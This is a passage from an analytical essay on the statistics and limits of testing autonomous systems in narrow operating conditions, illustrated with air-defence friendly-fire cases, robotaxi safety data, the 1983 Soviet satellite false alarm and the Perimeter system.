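How much the mismatch between human and machine descriptions matters depends on the design. It matters little for Phalanx, whose fixed program compares the same speeds and headings that appear in the engineers' description. It would apply fully to a gun that used a neural network to recognise missiles in camera images.

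### How much a run of clean tests can show

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of the situations it meets, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that *n* trials all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence that *p* is below some limit need a run so long that a system at the limit would get through it only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

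The approximation works because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. The result, which statisticians call the rule of three, is that *n* independent trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Thirty such trials, though they might make a convincing demonstration, are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

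*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. The car industry uses a more general version in the standard ISO 21448. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard requires test vehicles to cover a distance of −ln(*r*)/*A* without hazardous behaviour. Here *A* is the highest acceptable rate of such behaviour, and *r* is the testers' chosen risk of passing a system that exceeds that rate. If *r* is 0.05, the numerator is about 3. The paper adds that the tests must sufficiently cover the hazardous scenarios, including unknown ones, for instance through the choice of routes.

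A perfect run is a harsh requirement even for a good system. One that fails once in 2,000 trials is twice as good as a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires, but it would get through 3,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a technical report that uses automatic trains as its main example, gives a formula for tests that tolerate some failures:

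*n* ≥ (*z*₁₋α √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*₁₋β √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))² / (*p* − *p*₀)²

In this formula, *p*₀ is the limit and *p* is the failure rate engineers expect. α is the chance of rejecting a system that is as good as expected, β is the chance of accepting one whose failure rate is at the limit, and the *z* terms are the matching values of the normal distribution. For the system that fails once in 2,000 trials, with α at 20% and β at 5%, the formula gives about 20,000 trials.

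The trials must also match the mix of situations in which the system will be used. Wiesbrock imagines a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and a tester who reverses the numbers measures 86%. Customers in Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, would experience an accuracy of 90.7%.

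A navy is unlikely to fire 3,000 live missiles at a ship for each kind of attack, but the second premise is still plausible for point defence, mainly because physically similar attacks pose similar problems. A missile at 310 m/s poses nearly the same problem as one at 300 m/s, so engineers can test at intervals and trust the results in between. The premise would be false if performance dropped sharply between the tested points, for example if the radar mixed up two crossing tracks only at certain angles. Testing for wrong engagements costs less, since a crew can run the radars and computer with the gun unloaded and record which passing objects the system would have fired at.

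### How conditions multiply

A low overall failure rate can hide a situation in which the system always fails. Suppose ten yes-or-no conditions affect a system, such as whether it is dark, whether it is raining and whether there is more than one target. They combine into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations. If these are equally common and the system always fails in one but never in the others, its overall failure rate is 1 in 1,024, which meets a limit of 1 in 1,000. The second premise is that the results hold *throughout* the envelope, so a low overall rate is not enough to support it. Checking it directly would require 3,000 failure-free trials in each situation.

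| Yes-or-no conditions | Combinations | Clean trials, at 3,000 per combination |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 24,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.1 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3.1 billion |

Each yes-or-no condition that designers remove halves the number of combinations a system must handle. This is the strongest argument for narrow operating conditions, and it applies to both simple and sophisticated systems. Fencing road traffic out of a metro line removes dozens of conditions at once, while even a better driving program must handle all of them on an open road.

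Testers rarely try every combination of conditions, and they have some reason to think they don't need to. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a scheme that covers every pair or triple of values among the most influential conditions, along with the boundary values of continuous ones such as speed. With 20 yes-or-no conditions, eight well-chosen tests can include every pair of values, because each test covers 190 pairs. That is far fewer tests than trying every combination would take, but the scheme relies on failures arising from two or three conditions at a time, and it can miss a failure that occurs only when five coincide. Wiesbrock objects that combinatorial tests also ignore how often each situation occurs. This means they can expose faults but can't establish a failure rate.

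Wiesbrock's rule for dividing up an envelope expresses more exactly what the second premise needs. Under this rule, engineers keep splitting the envelope into classes until the system is likely to have the same failure rate across all samples within a class. Wiesbrock calls this the uniformity hypothesis, and concedes that engineers with realistic resources can hardly achieve it systematically.

Stopping too early can have serious consequences. Wiesbrock describes a train system that must miss no more than 1 in 100 million people on the track. If it misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 1 in 50 million people with dark skin, and the two groups are equally common, the average is about 1 in 100 million. The system then passes, although it misses people with dark skin twice as often as the requirement allows. Testers can prevent this by demanding the full standard of proof for each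 group separately, but this takes more trials.

### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock's study is the classic statement of the problem for open roads. In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. If *R* is the chance of getting through one mile without a failure, then *n* failure-free miles give a confidence of *C* = 1 − *R*ⁿ that the car is at least that reliable. Showing with 95% confidence that a car matches the human death rate takes 275 million failure-free miles, which is the rule of three again (3 divided by 0.0000000109). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time of the study, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

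This calculation assumes that the cars never kill anyone. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that they were 20% safer than human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so the failure-free distances for them are shorter, at 3.9 million and 1.6 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the safety of their cars by test-driving before release, and recommended simulation, pilot studies and regulations that adapt to new evidence. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) said that it might be impossible to gauge safety accurately until a great many of the cars were already on the roads.

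*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis had covered 271 million miles without a driver. By Waymo's count, they were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Waymo puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). An independent study, described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), compared crash rates over about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over that distance, this means about 64 crashes instead of about 203, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

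The evidence on crashes that seemed years away in 2016 now exists, at least for the places where Waymo drives. Evidence on deaths is harder to get. Although 271 million miles is almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, their figure applies only if nobody dies. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

The size of Waymo's advantage also depends on the choice of human benchmark. Avoiding 841 injury crashes in 271 million miles implies that human drivers would have had more than three per million miles, while Kalra and Paddock's national figure was 0.77 reported injuries per million. Busy city streets and unreported injuries may explain much of the gap.

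Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), thinks the RAND conclusion is correct and points out that it assumes an unchanging system in unchanging use. Waymo has updated its software and entered new cities while accumulating its miles, so its early miles are weaker evidence about its current cars. It also gathered much of the evidence only after the cars were driving without a human driver. Its record can support a decision to continue or expand, but someone had to allow the first driverless trips on much less evidence.

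### Trials that are not independent

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. Suppose a navy runs its trials in batches of 100, each on one afternoon with one type of drone and one sea state, and every trial in a batch has the same outcome. Its 3,000 trials then count as only 30 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined the problem for software that acts only when a demand arises. Their main example is the protection system of a nuclear power station, but a point defence gun works in a similar way. In their model, *x* is the chance that the system fails on any given demand, and λ is the chance that one failure follows another. The chance of *n* clean trials is

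(1 − *x*) × (1 − (1 − λ)*x* / (1 − *x*))ⁿ⁻¹

When λ equals *x*, the trials are independent and the expression reduces to (1 − *x*)ⁿ. A system that fails once in 1,000 demands then has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. When λ is 0.9, failures cluster with long gaps between them, and the chance rises to 74%. When λ is 1, the chance is 99.9% however many trials the testers run.

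Salako and Zhao build doubt about independence into the assessment. An assessor states in advance how likely it is that the trials are correlated, and the method calculates the lowest confidence in the system that fits those beliefs. If the assessor sees a 5% chance that good results come in runs, confidence at first rises almost as fast as it would for independent trials, then peaks and falls towards zero as the clean trials continue. It falls because an implausibly long perfect record gives the assessor more reason to suspect that the tests were too easy or that the scoring missed failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that assuming independence can change the result too much to ignore, though in some cases it makes little or no difference.

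Testers can also address the correlation directly by resetting the system between trials, varying the dates, places, crews and targets, and planting known faults to check that the tests catch them. A narrow envelope makes this easier because there are fewer hidden common causes to vary.

### An adversary who picks the worst case

Testers use trials to estimate how often a system fails in the mix of situations they sampled, but an enemy has no reason to present those situations in the same proportions. If one combination in 1,024 defeats a gun every time, the gun's failure rate is about 0.1% in representative trials but 100% against an enemy who has discovered the combination and can reproduce it.

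The best reply is to test against the worst case within stated bounds. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) discuss AI systems that run operations such as logistics, power grids and hospitals, where average performance is a weak guide because rare failures can cause most of the harm. They propose that engineers define a set of possible disturbances and treat the design as a game. An adversary picks the most damaging disturbance in the set, and the designer looks for the decision rule that loses least against it. They also argue that greater autonomy requires more structure, including explicit constraints and stress tests of this kind.

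Point defence suits this approach because physics restricts what an attacker can do. A missile has to reach the ship, its engine limits its speed, and it can turn only so sharply. Engineers can search the remaining possibilities for the worst one. A surprise is still possible, for example if an enemy sends cheap drones to use up the ship's ammunition before the missiles arrive.

Unless a system behaves consistently from one case to the next, passing the hardest test doesn't show that it will manage easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) concludes that worst-case analysis is not guaranteed to work for self-driving systems unless engineers design the autopilot carefully. The paper expresses doubt that designers can guarantee the necessary rationality in end-to-end AI systems, in which a single learned model turns sensor data into driving commands. Even a sound worst-case guarantee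 covers only the disturbances included in the analysis, so a capable enemy will try to cause others.

### The risk from outside the envelope

No amount of testing inside an envelope reveals what the system does outside it. Let *q* be the chance that the system is outside its envelope when it acts, *p*_in the chance of harm when it is inside, and *p*_out the chance of harm when it is outside. Then

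P(harm) = (1 − *q*) × *p*_in + *q* × *p*_out

A system might cause harm once in 10,000 actions inside its envelope (*p*_in = 0.0001) and once in 10 outside it (*p*_out = 0.1), with 1% of its actions falling outside (*q* = 0.01). The probability that an action is inside the envelope and causes harm is then 0.000099, and the probability that it is outside and causes harm is 0.001, for a total of about 0.0011. The 1% of actions outside the envelope therefore cause 91% of the harm.

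| Change to the system | Total chance of harm |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.0011 |
| Ten times safer inside | 0.0010 |
| Outside half as often | 0.0006 |
| Detects 90% of exits and falls back, with a 0.001 chance of harm when it does | 0.0002 |
| Envelope narrower on paper: half the risk inside, but outside three times as often | 0.0030 |

In this example, the third premise matters most. Making the system ten times safer inside its operating conditions removes only about 8% of the harm, and might take years of engineering and ten times as many trials to prove. A detector that catches nine in ten exits from those conditions, together with a safe fallback, removes about 80%.

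The last row shows the risk of narrowing an envelope. Designers can make an envelope easier to test by excluding difficult conditions, but those conditions still occur. If a delivery robot's envelope excludes rain, the robot is outside its envelope whenever it rains. Narrowing the envelope reduces the overall risk only if something keeps the system out of the excluded conditions, such as a wall, a schedule or a reliable rain sensor.

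For point defence, the premise is plausible because a trained crew aboard the ship can watch the airspace and switch off automatic mode. It would be false if the ship sailed into a busy strait with the mode still on and nobody reacted. The fallback of holding fire is also dangerous, because the ship could be lost if the approaching object is a missile. An enemy can deliberately raise *q* by attacking when airliners are overhead. Robotaxis and general-purpose software agents meet far more variety than a ship's gun, and their designers have to detect more ways of leaving the operating conditions.

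### Tolerable harm and stable limits

The fourth premise is plausible for a gun on the open sea because its shells don't travel far and its magazine soon runs out, so the damage from one mistake can't spread. The premise would be false if the worst case were shooting down a full passenger airliner and nobody would accept that risk to protect the ship. Mistakes in other narrow situations can do much more harm.

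The size of the worst harm also determines how much testing is enough. Suppose a navy will accept an average of one wrongful death per 1,000 engagements. If a mistake kills one person, the mistake rate must be below 1 in 1,000, and about 3,000 trials without a mistake can show that. If a mistake kills 200, the rate must be below 1 in 200,000, which takes about 600,000 such trials to show. When the possible harm is large enough, no practical number of trials is sufficient, and the designers have to reduce the harm a mistake can do.

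The fifth premise is plausible for a gun fixed to a deck and running a fixed program. It would be false if a crew gradually widened the range of speeds that counts as threatening, or if engineers updated the software without repeating the tests. The envelope can also go out of date while the gun stays the same, because enemies develop new missiles. After any of these changes, the old trials are weaker evidence, and testers may have to restart part of the count of 3,000. A good record can create pressure to widen the limits, although it is evidence only about the conditions in which the system has operated.

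## Air defence errors in the conditions the systems were built for

Air defence weapons have seen enough combat to check the first two premises, that engineers can describe the situation well enough to test a system in it and that the test results hold throughout. In several well-documented cases, a weapon or its crew fired on a friendly ship or aircraft, or on an airliner, while doing its assigned job. If both premises were true of these weapons, serious mistakes would instead come mainly from unapproved uses. Most of these cases involved missiles with a much longer range than the Phalanx gun, and in most of them a person decided to fire. They are therefore better evidence about how predictable the surroundings were than about machines acting alone, though a situation that misleads a trained crew may well mislead a program too.

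### Two aircraft lost to Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires missiles at ballistic missiles and aircraft. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, its role during the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's radar picked it up. The battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery and showed the symbol for one on the crew's screen. The battery queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a transponder that answers coded signals from its own side, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.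 They launched a missile, which killed both airmen.

The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world. The Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also concluded that the aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of what else was flying. If the battery's crew had waited, the system would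 probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

The first premise failed here even though the criteria were exact, because they also fit a friendly jet coming in to land, one of the most common events near an air base. Planners had written a procedure for transponder failure, but it only helped aircrew who knew that their transponder had failed, and this crew did not know.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened, based on the military's summary. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also marked the jet's track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and judged that the supposed missile was heading towards the battery. The matching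 reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches.

As with correlated trials, the matching reports were weaker evidence than they seemed. If each battery mistakes one jet in 1,000 for a missile and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about one jet in a million. But these batteries were watching the same aircraft with the same kind of equipment. If the second always repeats the first's mistake, both will be wrong about one jet in 1,000.

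### Why most alarms can be false

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties (single flights by one aircraft) and nine enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. If *M* is the number of missiles, *A* the number of friendly sorties, *d* the chance that the system recognises a missile and *f* the chance that it mistakes a sortie for one, then the chance that an alarm is real is

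*dM* / (*dM* + *fA*)

The Board's public summary gives no value for *f*, so the rates in this table are assumptions. The table also assumes that the system recognises all nine missiles.

| Friendly sorties mistaken for missiles | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
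| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 4% |

If a system classified 99.9% of friendly flights correctly, more than four in five of its alarms would still be false. To keep false alarms to 1% of all alarms, it could misclassify only about one friendly sortie in 450,000. Patriot units are known to have fired on two friendly aircraft and nine enemy missiles in this campaign, so 18% of those 11 targets were friendly, even after people had reviewed the alarms.

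Each sortie may also pass several batteries, and each battery could make a mistake. If all of the roughly 60 Patriot units had observed every sortie, they would have made about 2.5 million observations, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three mistakes. The real number of observations was lower, but the Board also put the possible total in the millions and concluded that even very unlikely failures could lead to mistakes.

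A missing transponder reply is weaker evidence than it seems for the same reason. Suppose that one friendly flight in 100 has a broken transponder, and that one in 50 of those flies a path that meets the criteria for a missile. Both would then be true of one flight in 5,000, which over 41,000 sorties gives about eight false alarms, nearly as many as there were missiles.

All of these figures depend on the ratio of friendly to enemy objects as well as on the weapon. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, a system that mistook one sortie in 1,000 would have had the same 41 false alarms, but they would have been only 4% of the total. The same system can therefore give trustworthy alarms in one war and mostly false ones in another, so the second premise fails if the ratio varies widely within the envelope. Testers who mostly fly target missiles at a battery will learn a lot about *d*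 but very little about how far a crew in Iraq should trust an alarm.

### Phalanx, chaff and a towed target

The clearest case of a weapon firing without human approval happened on 25 February 1991. The battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi forces, and the frigate USS Jarrett was two or three miles away. The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of reflective material that confuses a missile's radar. The Jarrett's Phalanx gun, which was in automatic mode, fired a burst at the chaff, and about four rounds hit the Missouri. One went through the ship's upper structure and a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

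The U.S. Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* attributes the burst to an unexplained malfunction during a real attack, in which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places the burst later that afternoon, when another ship mistook smoke from a burning oil well for a missile launch. In both accounts, the gun was operating in the conditions it was designed for, since firing chaff is a standard response to the missiles Phalanx is meant to stop.

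A chaff cloud drifts with the wind and should fail the gun's minimum-speed test, so either the radar measured its speed wrongly or the settings let it through. The description of the situation also left out neighbouring ships. The gun's cut-outs protect its own ship's masts and decks, but not another ship behind the target. The rounds reached the Missouri at no less than twice the gun's effective range, although they had lost most of their energy.

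In June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, a Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6E attack aircraft that was towing its practice target. Both crew members ejected safely. The sky was clear, and the ship's crew knew to expect an aircraft towing a target. The Japanese inquiry blamed human error, although The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* notes that early suspicion fell on the gun. The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported that the gunnery officer ordered fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and that the captain failed to notice the mistake.

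These were about the simplest conditions in which a crew could use the gun, and a human gave the order to fire. The exercise was safe only if the crew held fire until the aircraft was clear. This limit was declared, but Phalanx could not enforce it because it has no means of identifying which of two approaching objects the crew wants to hit.

### The Vincennes and the Gettysburg

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iran Air Airbus over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system, Aegis, combines radar tracks and can launch missiles automatically, but the captain authorised the two missiles himself, about seven minutes after the airliner took off. The airliner was climbing along a civilian air route with its transponder sending a civilian code, but the cruiser's crew, who were also fighting Iranian gunboats, came to believe that it was an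 F-14 fighter descending towards them.

The US Navy's investigators found that Aegis had recorded the airliner's climb correctly. The assumption that people under attack would read accurate data correctly proved wrong. The Navy had bought Aegis to defend ships against aircraft, but it had sent this ship to a narrow gulf where airliners and fighters used the same airport.

USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, made a similar mistake in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. It fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. One missile hit a jet after its crew had ejected, and the other passed within two plane-lengths of a second jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. The ship's crew had misidentified the jets as anti-ship cruise missiles, and the captain again made the decision to fire.

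Several sources of information failed that night. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists intermittent faults in the ship's IFF equipment and repeated losses of Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage to land a helicopter, and a radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar. The sailors on watch did not know the IFF was faulty. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), they also believed all friendly aircraft had landed, so they tagged the jets as "unknown". After the first report of firing, the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes.

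Investigators still blamed the captain most, because other information indicated that the aircraft were friendly. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to poor joint training, backup and cohesion, and does not mention the equipment. The cruiser had indeed spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. But a Navy officer told The War Zone that the IFF software problem affected other types of ship, so it is hard to treat the shootdown as one crew's lapse.

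Handling aircraft that return to a carrier at night during an attack is a normal part of a cruiser's work, so the ship was within its intended operating conditions by any ordinary description of its mission. The mistake was to assume that test results from a ship with working identification equipment would still apply after that equipment had degraded.

### Trusting the machine too much

Pentagon rules exempt some point defence weapons from senior review if a person supervises them, but supervision helps only when the supervisor can recognise the machine's mistakes. The British inquiry found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training concentrated on generic threats and gave little attention to false alarms. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army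 admitted that officers had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at tracking everything else in the air.

The display may have made this worse. Patriot's computers display their classifications as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. An operator who sees a missile icon does not automatically see how narrowly the object met the criteria, and few people would check with a minute to decide.

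Trusting the machine is reasonable in a heavy attack, when nearly every alarm is real and hesitation lets missiles through, but it is dangerous when most alarms are false. With 41 false alarms and nine real ones, an operator who approves everything fires on 41 friendly aircraft. An operator who rejects 90% of the false alarms fires on about four, but might also reject a real alarm. Training can shift the balance between these errors, but it cannot give operators information that their equipment doesn't show.

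*Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that investigators also found the Gettysburg's crew relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. In effect, the crew treated the lack of a friendly signal as evidence about the jets, when it was partly evidence about their own equipment. A clear warning that the IFF had failed might have helped more than general advice to be sceptical. Such advice could even have done harm on the Vincennes, where the crew were wrong despite correct data from the machine.

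### A narrow task in surroundings that were not narrow

These weapons all had the narrow task of firing at whatever was attacking the ship or site, but their surroundings were much more varied. Patriot operated among thousands of friendly flights, some with broken transponders, and the Gettysburg operated near jets that its crew thought had already landed. Limiting a weapon to one task does not limit what else can appear in the sky, and many other objects resemble the target in speed, direction or radar echo.

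Nobody had declared the conditions in Iraq to be outside Patriot's envelope. The US deployed up to 40 units there with a defined job, and Patriot crews followed the rules of engagement when they fired at the Tornado. Defenders of the criterion could reply that the situations were not bounded, so the errors don't count against it. The Defense Science Board's finding that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software were a poor match for the conditions in Iraq gives this reply some support. But if officials exclude conditions only after an accident in them, the criterion can never turn out to be wrong, and it doesn't help anyone who must decide beforehand.

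More testing would not always have been enough either. The Board found that the encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly in Iraq, and that many training exercises had already revealed the same weakness. The military used the system anyway, and the Board was puzzled that the exercises had never led to a lasting fix.

Some of the remedies restrict the conditions in which the weapon operates instead of improving the weapon. The Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, and the British inquiry noted that the Tornado might have taken a different route if planners had considered where Patriot missiles could reach. The physicist Theodore Postol, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, pointed out that with Iraq's air force grounded there was no reason to fire at any aeroplane. His point about base rates is sound, but a rule against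 firing at aeroplanes would not have been enough by itself, since the crews believed they were firing at missiles.

### The attacks these weapons stopped

The weapons also protected people, which a list of errors does not show. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas in 2003. The Defense Science Board counts eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. On the night of the Gettysburg's mistake, the Truman's strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Houthi forces had tried to attack the US Navy more than 200 times since October 2023. In January 2024, a Phalanx on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down one of their cruise missiles about a mile from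 the ship.

People have also died because a crew held fire. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship had a Phalanx, but the crew had not put it in automatic mode. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* explains that a briefing had warned of attacks in the Gulf, but that Iraq was practically an ally and its aircraft did not seem threatening. The following year, the crew of the Vincennes, also in the Gulf, made the opposite mistake and shot down an airliner.

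People also fire on their own side when no automatic classification is involved. During one night battle in 1991, American crews using thermal sights mistook each other's vehicles for Iraqi ones. The Pentagon's account lists six soldiers killed and ten vehicles damaged or destroyed, nine of them hit by American tank rounds. On 4 December 2026, an American fighter shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz amid Iranian drone and missile threats (The New Voice of Ukraine, *CENTCOM confirms American F-16 that crashed near Strait of Hormuz was downed*, 2026). *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the military called the shootdown "incorrect targeting" and is still investigating. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) counts four US fighters lost to apparent friendly fire in that conflict.

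These cases show that a human decision doesn't always prevent such mistakes. They aren't evidence that automation makes fewer of them, because a tank battle and a missile attack present very different problems, and the inquiries don't give error rates for manual and automated defence under similar conditions.

The figures for Patriot support deploying the system in Iraq more strongly than running it largely automatically. Nine missiles in 30 days is about one every three days, so the number of attacks seldom left crews short of time, although a single attack still could. The Defense Science Board concluded that operators should have more control over the system's major actions. It also acknowledged that heavy missile attacks would require the automatic design, and it expected future wars to bring missiles and aircraft at the same time.

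## Narrow situations in which great harm is possible

Patriot's mistakes in Iraq killed three people, and the missiles from the Vincennes killed 290. Shooting down a full airliner is close to the worst that one mistake by an air defence weapon can do. The fourth premise, that the worst harm possible inside the situation is tolerable, is therefore at least arguable for these weapons. But the premise doesn't follow from the situation being narrow and well defined, because those properties concern what a system may encounter, and the harm depends on the effects of its actions. A system with one input and one action can destroy a city if the action launches a nuclear missile.

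### Retaliation on warning

A state could program its nuclear missiles to launch as soon as its sensors detect an attack. In some ways, this system would operate in a narrower situation than a naval gun does. The sensors would watch known missile fields for the heat of a launch, and very little else on the ground looks like that from space.

By 1983 the Soviet Union had satellites that did this. According to Podvig (2025), *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, on the night of 26 September a computer algorithm reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more, which together counted as a missile attack. The alarm apparently went up the chain of command automatically, as far as the General Staff. The crew on duty found no fault in the equipment or software, but the satellite's pictures did not confirm the launches, and the officer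 in charge, Stanislav Petrov, reported that the alarm was false.

Sunlight reflected from clouds probably caused the false alarm. Soviet engineers had the satellites view the American missile fields at a grazing angle, so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the light reflected from below. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) suggest in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that near the autumn equinox, the sun and the satellite lined up with some high clouds over Montana. The clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite, with little air above them to weaken it. The satellite was monitoring the intended area for the intended signal, but its designers had not accounted for this rare combination of ordinary conditions.

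Petrov also used information that the algorithm did not have. The system reported only five launches, and he believed that any American first strike would be massive. He knew that the satellites were new and that false alarms happened.

Real attacks are even rarer here than they were for Patriot. Nobody has ever launched a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union or Russia, so every alarm of one has been false, however accurate the sensors were. The harm from acting on a false alarm also makes adequate testing impossible in practice. Suppose a mistaken launch would kill ten million people, and a government will accept an average of one wrongful death per 1,000 alerts. The chance of a mistaken launch could then be at most 1 in 10 billion per alert. Showing this would take about 30 billion alerts without a mistake.

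Podvig thinks popular accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war exaggerate the danger. Soviet planners had considered launching on warning and rejected it. Under their procedure, the leaders would first issue a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the leaders could still decide not to respond. The false alarm is therefore good evidence of what an automatic system might have done, but much weaker evidence that the world came close to war.

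The planners could wait because they expected enough missiles to survive. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would be left after an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. The Soviet Union gave its leaders more time by building forces that could survive a first strike, much as a navy can give a ship's crew more time by keeping a radar aircraft overhead. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has included reliable data on a missile launch as a possible ground for using nuclear weapons, although Podvig suspects that the basic procedure remains the same.

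### Perimeter

If a country waits for nuclear explosions before retaliating, the first ones might kill the people who would give the order. Soviet engineers built a backup called Perimeter, whose rockets broadcast launch orders to missile silos as they fly. According to Podvig, a reserve command post could issue the order only after the leadership had sent the preliminary command. The post also had to confirm nuclear explosions and establish that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were lost.

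Sources disagree about how much of this was automatic. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with Russians who designed and operated the system. He reported that a small team performed some mechanical procedures at a radio station and machines did the rest. In a test in November 1984, a rocket relayed a launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to Kamchatka. RAND describes a "Dead Hand" that can launch without real-time commands from national leaders, and lists a false indication from it as one of three routes to an inadvertent nuclear war.

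Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes a 1985 document in which Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for fully automated retaliation had received too little attention. Belyakov was well placed to know what existed, and is unlikely to have complained about the neglect of a system that the military had tested a year earlier. The 1984 test shows that missiles could launch without their local crews, but a person at the command post could still have decided whether to send the order.

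Even if Blair is right, Perimeter's conditions were few and exact, and the General Staff would activate the system only in a crisis. The conditions were less independent than they look, because one explosion near Moscow could both trigger the sensors and cut the telephone lines. Nobody limited the system's effects, which Blair describes as a salvo of thousands of warheads. Designers could hardly have set a low limit, because a nuclear deterrent works by threatening intolerable harm.

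### The anti-personnel mine

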